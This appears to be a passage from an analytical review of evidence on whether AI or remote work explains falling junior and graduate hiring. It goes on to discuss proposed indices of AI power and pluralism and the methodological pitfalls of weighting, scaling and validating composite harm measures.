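Remote work and AI look like about equally good explanations when analysed separately, but when they are analysed together, remote work keeps most of its effect and AI loses most of its effect. This could happen even if AI were the true cause, because an analysis of two overlapping causes tends to attribute more of the effect to the one that researchers have measured more accurately. Lambert and Schindler simulated this problem and found that the AI measure would have to contain an implausible amount of random error to explain the result. Their simulation doesn't cover systematic error, such as exposure scores that are too high for occupations whose tasks AI can do in theory but employers don't trust it to do.

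They also looked at actual remote work. Firms that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later shifted further away from junior staff than firms with similar exposure to both AI and remote work. They could not run the same test for AI because they had no equivalent record of which firms adopted it. They studied only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025, so they don't claim to rule out large effects of AI on employment.

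Brynjolfsson and colleagues tried to reproduce this analysis with ADP's data, and AI exposure still predicted a decline in junior hiring after they accounted for remote work. The results may differ because Brynjolfsson and colleagues defined "junior" by age, while Lambert and Schindler used job level and work history.

People also disagree about when the decline began. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the Harvard economist David Deming says junior hiring started to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT existed. He cites a chart by Lambert and Schindler, but they describe the same series as dipping in 2020 and 2021 and then turning sharply down from late 2022. An early start would count against AI as the original cause, though AI could still have had an effect later.

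### Recent graduates

The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* compares young graduates with young people who did not go to college, who are much less likely to work in jobs exposed to AI. Unemployment rose in both groups over three years, which the institute takes as a sign that AI is probably not driving the weak job market. This is reasonable evidence that AI is not the main cause, but AI could still have added to a general slowdown. For example, if unemployment had risen by 3 points among graduates and 2 points in the other group, the extra point would still need an explanation.

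Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* tracks how recent graduates have fared relative to other workers over time. Their position had been getting worse for years before generative AI spread, and only 3.7 per cent of firms said they used AI in September 2023. AI can't have started the decline, though it may have sped it up. An analysis by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York supports another explanation, remote work. According to OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), the bank found that companies were less likely to hire recent graduates for jobs that people can do remotely, and that AI did not explain the rise in young graduates' unemployment.

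Comparing occupations has another weakness, because a graduate who can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop isn't counted in the exposed group. Orr, Tucker and Warren (2026), in *Graduating Into Disruption*, avoid this by assigning exposure to college majors, based on the jobs each major's graduates usually took before AI tools spread. A computer science graduate therefore counts as exposed whatever job they take.

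### Separating the two explanations

Jobs that are exposed to only one of the two influences offer the clearest test, because the explanations make different predictions about them.

| Kind of job | Examples | If AI is the cause | If remote work is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| More exposed to AI, can be remote | Software developers | Junior hiring falls | Junior hiring falls |
| More exposed to AI, done in person | Bank tellers, receptionists | Junior hiring falls | Little change |
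| Less exposed to AI, can be remote | Family therapists, lawyers | Little change | Junior hiring falls |
| Less exposed to AI, done in person | Electricians, janitors | Little change | Little change |

Only occupations in the two middle rows can help separate the effect of AI from that of remote work, and there are relatively few of them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that even among jobs that people can't do from home, young people's employment grew more slowly in those more exposed to AI. This suggests that AI is at least part of the cause. Lambert and Schindler's result for firms that advertised remote work suggests that remote work is another part, and the two findings are compatible.

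Records of which firms use AI, and for what, would help more than further exposure scores. Lambert and Schindler cite a Danish study that linked surveys of AI adoption to official employment records and found little effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's release. But firms that adopt AI differ from those that don't, and if fast-growing firms adopt it first, their growth could hide jobs that AI replaced. Researchers would learn more from cases where something unrelated to growth determined who got AI, such as when a supplier gave some offices access a year before others.

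### Why a gap is not yet a structural harm

Suppose 100 young people work in jobs exposed to AI and 100 in other jobs, and ten move from the first group to the second. Employment in the exposed jobs is now 18 per cent lower than in the others (90 against 110), although everyone still has a job. The real change was partly like this, but less harmless. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at the ADP firms fell by only about 2 per cent, because growth in the less exposed jobs offset most of the decline.

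The gap between exposed and unexposed jobs can also understate harm. If AI reduced young people's employment by 5 per cent in every occupation, the gap would be zero. Conversely, a graduate who moves from a planned career in accounting to a better-paid one in nursing would count towards the gap despite suffering no lasting loss. To measure harm, researchers need to know what happened to the people, including how long they were out of work and what they earned several years later.

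Whether the harm is structural depends on why employers stopped hiring juniors. One possible reason is that training beginners is expensive and rivals can hire them away once they are skilled. If AI does the routine work that used to pay for this training, each firm may prefer to let others train beginners, and in ten years every firm might be short of experienced staff. One firm that resumed hiring juniors would change little, so the harm would be structural by Zwetsloot and Dafoe's one-agent test. Payroll data can't confirm this explanation, but researchers could check whether firms cut junior hiring most where experienced staff often move to competitors.

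### An index of power that has no scores yet

Even a reliable estimate of lost jobs would leave out most of the harms that people attribute to AI, so some researchers want an index that covers more. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Power Disparity Index*, propose one for the balance of power between technology companies, governments, universities and civil society. They follow the political scientist Robert Dahl in treating power as a relation in which one actor, A, gets another, B, to do what A wants. They describe each relation by six quantities:

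power of A over B = (bases, means, scope, degree, cost to A, cost to B)

Suppose a technology company wants a university laboratory to study a particular subject. The company's money and computers are the bases of its power, and a research grant is the means of using them. The scope is the behaviour the company can affect, here the laboratory's choice of subject. If the grant raises the chance that the laboratory takes up the subject from 20 to 50 per cent, the degree of power is 30 percentage points. The costs are what the company gives up to exert influence and what the laboratory gives up by complying. The domain is the number of laboratories the company can influence this way.

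Four groups have 12 such relations, since each has some power over the other three. With six quantities for each relation, the index needs at least 72 values, and more if it separates large companies from start-ups. Many would be hard to obtain. To know the degree, for example, researchers need to estimate what the laboratory would have done without the grant.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues recommend choosing the indicators by the Delphi method, in which experts answer several rounds of questions anonymously. Organisers would first ask open questions about what the index should cover, then ask about particular groups, indicators and data sources. After each round, they would summarise the answers and let the experts revise their own, until the answers stopped changing. Anonymity matters because a charity's representative might hesitate to contradict a well-known company or professor. But experts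 can agree on a mistake, and their answers can also stop changing while they still disagree about values.

The 2025 paper recommends this procedure but doesn't carry it out. It covers the first of the ten steps for building an index in a handbook by the OECD and the EU's Joint Research Centre, a theoretical framework, and contains no data, weights or scores. Its claim that technology companies are gaining power rests on trends such as growing private investment, which are changes in the bases of power. The index would have to measure whether the companies have used those resources to change what others do. The researchers also say that some differences in power are desirable, such as governments' ability to regulate companies, so a higher score would not necessarily mean more harm.

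### An index of pluralism that has some

Rashid Mushkani's *Measuring What Matters: The AI Pluralism Index* (2026) defines pluralism as the degree to which affected people can shape an AI system's aims, data, safeguards and use. The index it introduces scores AI producers from 0 to 1 on participation, inclusivity, transparency and accountability, and averages the four scores with equal weights. Producers get credit only for practices that leave public evidence, such as the minutes of an advisory board or a published audit.

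The main difficulty is missing evidence, so the index calculates three scores. For example, a producer might have public evidence on four of ten indicators, with marks on those four that add up to 2.

- **Known indicators only:** 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5
- **Unknown counts as 0:** 2 ÷ 10 = 0.2
- **Unknown counts as 1:** (2 + 6) ÷ 10 = 0.8

In the pilot, OpenAI scored 0.32 on known indicators, Anthropic 0.20, and the other producers between 0.12 and 0.17. The researchers had evidence on about 40 per cent of the indicators for OpenAI and about 18 per cent for the median producer. If coverage was the same in all four areas, OpenAI's score on all indicators could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.73, and a producer with a known score of 0.14 and 18 per cent coverage could be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.85. These ranges overlap almost completely, so the pilot can't show which producer is more pluralistic, though it is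 better evidence of how little producers publish.

Mushkani describes suitable reliability checks, including having two people code a sample of the evidence and testing whether the ranking changes when one of the four areas is left out. The paper reports no results from these checks. Mushkani acknowledges that a company could raise its score by publishing documents without changing what it does.

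### How weights change a ranking

Two hypothetical countries each have a score from 0 to 100 for job loss due to AI, and another for the share of wrong automated decisions that people fail to get corrected. On both scales, 100 is the worst harm.

| | Job loss | Uncorrected decisions | Equal weights | Weights of 0.4 and 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 80 | 30 | 55 | 50 |
| Country B | 40 | 60 | 50 | 52 |

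With equal weights, country A is worse off. If the weight on job loss falls below 3/7 (about 0.43), country B is worse off, as happens with weights of 0.4 for job loss and 0.6 for uncorrected mistakes. Facts about the two countries can't determine which weight is right, because the weight expresses how much job loss matters compared with uncorrected mistakes.

Even when an index weights its indicators equally, its ranking of countries can depend on how each indicator is scaled. Suppose an index of harm averages a job-loss score and one other score, both out of 100. Country A lost 8 per cent of its jobs and country B lost 4 per cent, and their other scores are 30 and 60. If the designers give the worst possible score to a 10 per cent job loss, the job-loss scores are 80 and 40, and country A ranks as more harmed, with 55 to country B's 50. If they set the worst score at 20 per cent instead,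 the job-loss scores halve to 40 and 20, and country B ranks as more harmed, with 40 to country A's 35.

A careful publisher would report the range of weights over which a ranking holds. If one country were worse on both indicators, it would rank worse under any positive weights, so people who disagreed about values could still accept the result.

### Two kinds of indicator

The parts of an index should correlate if they are all effects of one underlying condition, in which case they are called reflective indicators. For example, answers to several questions about worry, sleep and tension may all reflect a person's anxiety, so they should rise and fall together, and dropping one question changes little. Formative indicators instead jointly define the concept. If "hardship in the past year" means losing a job, a home or a relative, these events need not occur together, and dropping one changes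 what the index measures.

A common check for reflective indicators is Cronbach's alpha. When the indicators are on the same standard scale, it is:

alpha = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of indicators and r is the average correlation between them. Four indicators with an average correlation of 0.5 have an alpha of 0.8, which researchers usually consider good. With an average correlation of 0.05, alpha is 0.17. In a test of anxiety, an alpha that low would suggest that the questions don't measure the same thing. In an index that adds up job losses, uncorrected decisions and false news reports, it would only show that the three harms don't tend to occur in the same places.

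Applying the check to the second index could make it worse. A designer who removed indicators until alpha rose might drop false news because it doesn't correlate with the rest, but keep two nearly identical measures of unemployment, which would count unemployment twice. The designer should instead justify the indicators and weights directly, for instance by showing that each indicator covers something the others miss.

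AI exposure scores are closer to reflective indicators, since they are rival estimates of one quantity. Brynjolfsson and colleagues were therefore right to repeat their analysis with five alternative measures, and they found falling employment for young people in the most exposed jobs with all five. The four parts of the Pluralism Index look formative. A company can publish a great deal and still give the public no say, as some in the pilot seemed to do, so a low correlation between transparency and participation would not be a fault in the index. Composite measures of structural racism also require a choice between reflective and formative indicators.

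### One number or several

Publishing the indicators separately avoids having to weight them and, as in public health, helps identify something a government could change. Averages can hide the worst figures, so an agency that investigated only places with an average above 60 would miss country A's job-loss score of 80.

Supporters of a single index of AI harm usually argue that ministers and voters won't study dozens of figures. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues point to the Human Development Index, which combines health, education and income and helped to turn attention away from income alone. They also cite the Herfindahl–Hirschman Index, which US regulators use to judge whether a few firms dominate a market. It is the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares, so a market split 50, 30 and 20 per cent scores 2,500 + 900 + 400, or 3,800. This is a weaker precedent because it combines only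 market shares, while an index of harm would have to weigh different kinds of harm, such as lost jobs and wrong decisions, against each other.

Separate figures can also mislead. As with the financial measures, the more indicators a government publishes, the more likely one is to raise a false alarm by chance, and newspapers may report only that one. Readers who look at every indicator still have to decide which matter most, and they may do so less openly than an index's designer, who has to publish the weights.

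Decision-makers can also get a summary without averaging. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose publishing a profile of each actor and an assessment of each relation alongside a written report. They call a single figure for an actor's total power "futile". Mushkani suggests that organisations buying AI should use the Pluralism Index as a checklist, with a minimum score in each area and a minimum level of evidence. The buyer gets a yes or no, and a supplier can't make up for lacking a complaints process by publishing more documents. Someone still has to choose the minimums, but the supplier can see which one it failed.
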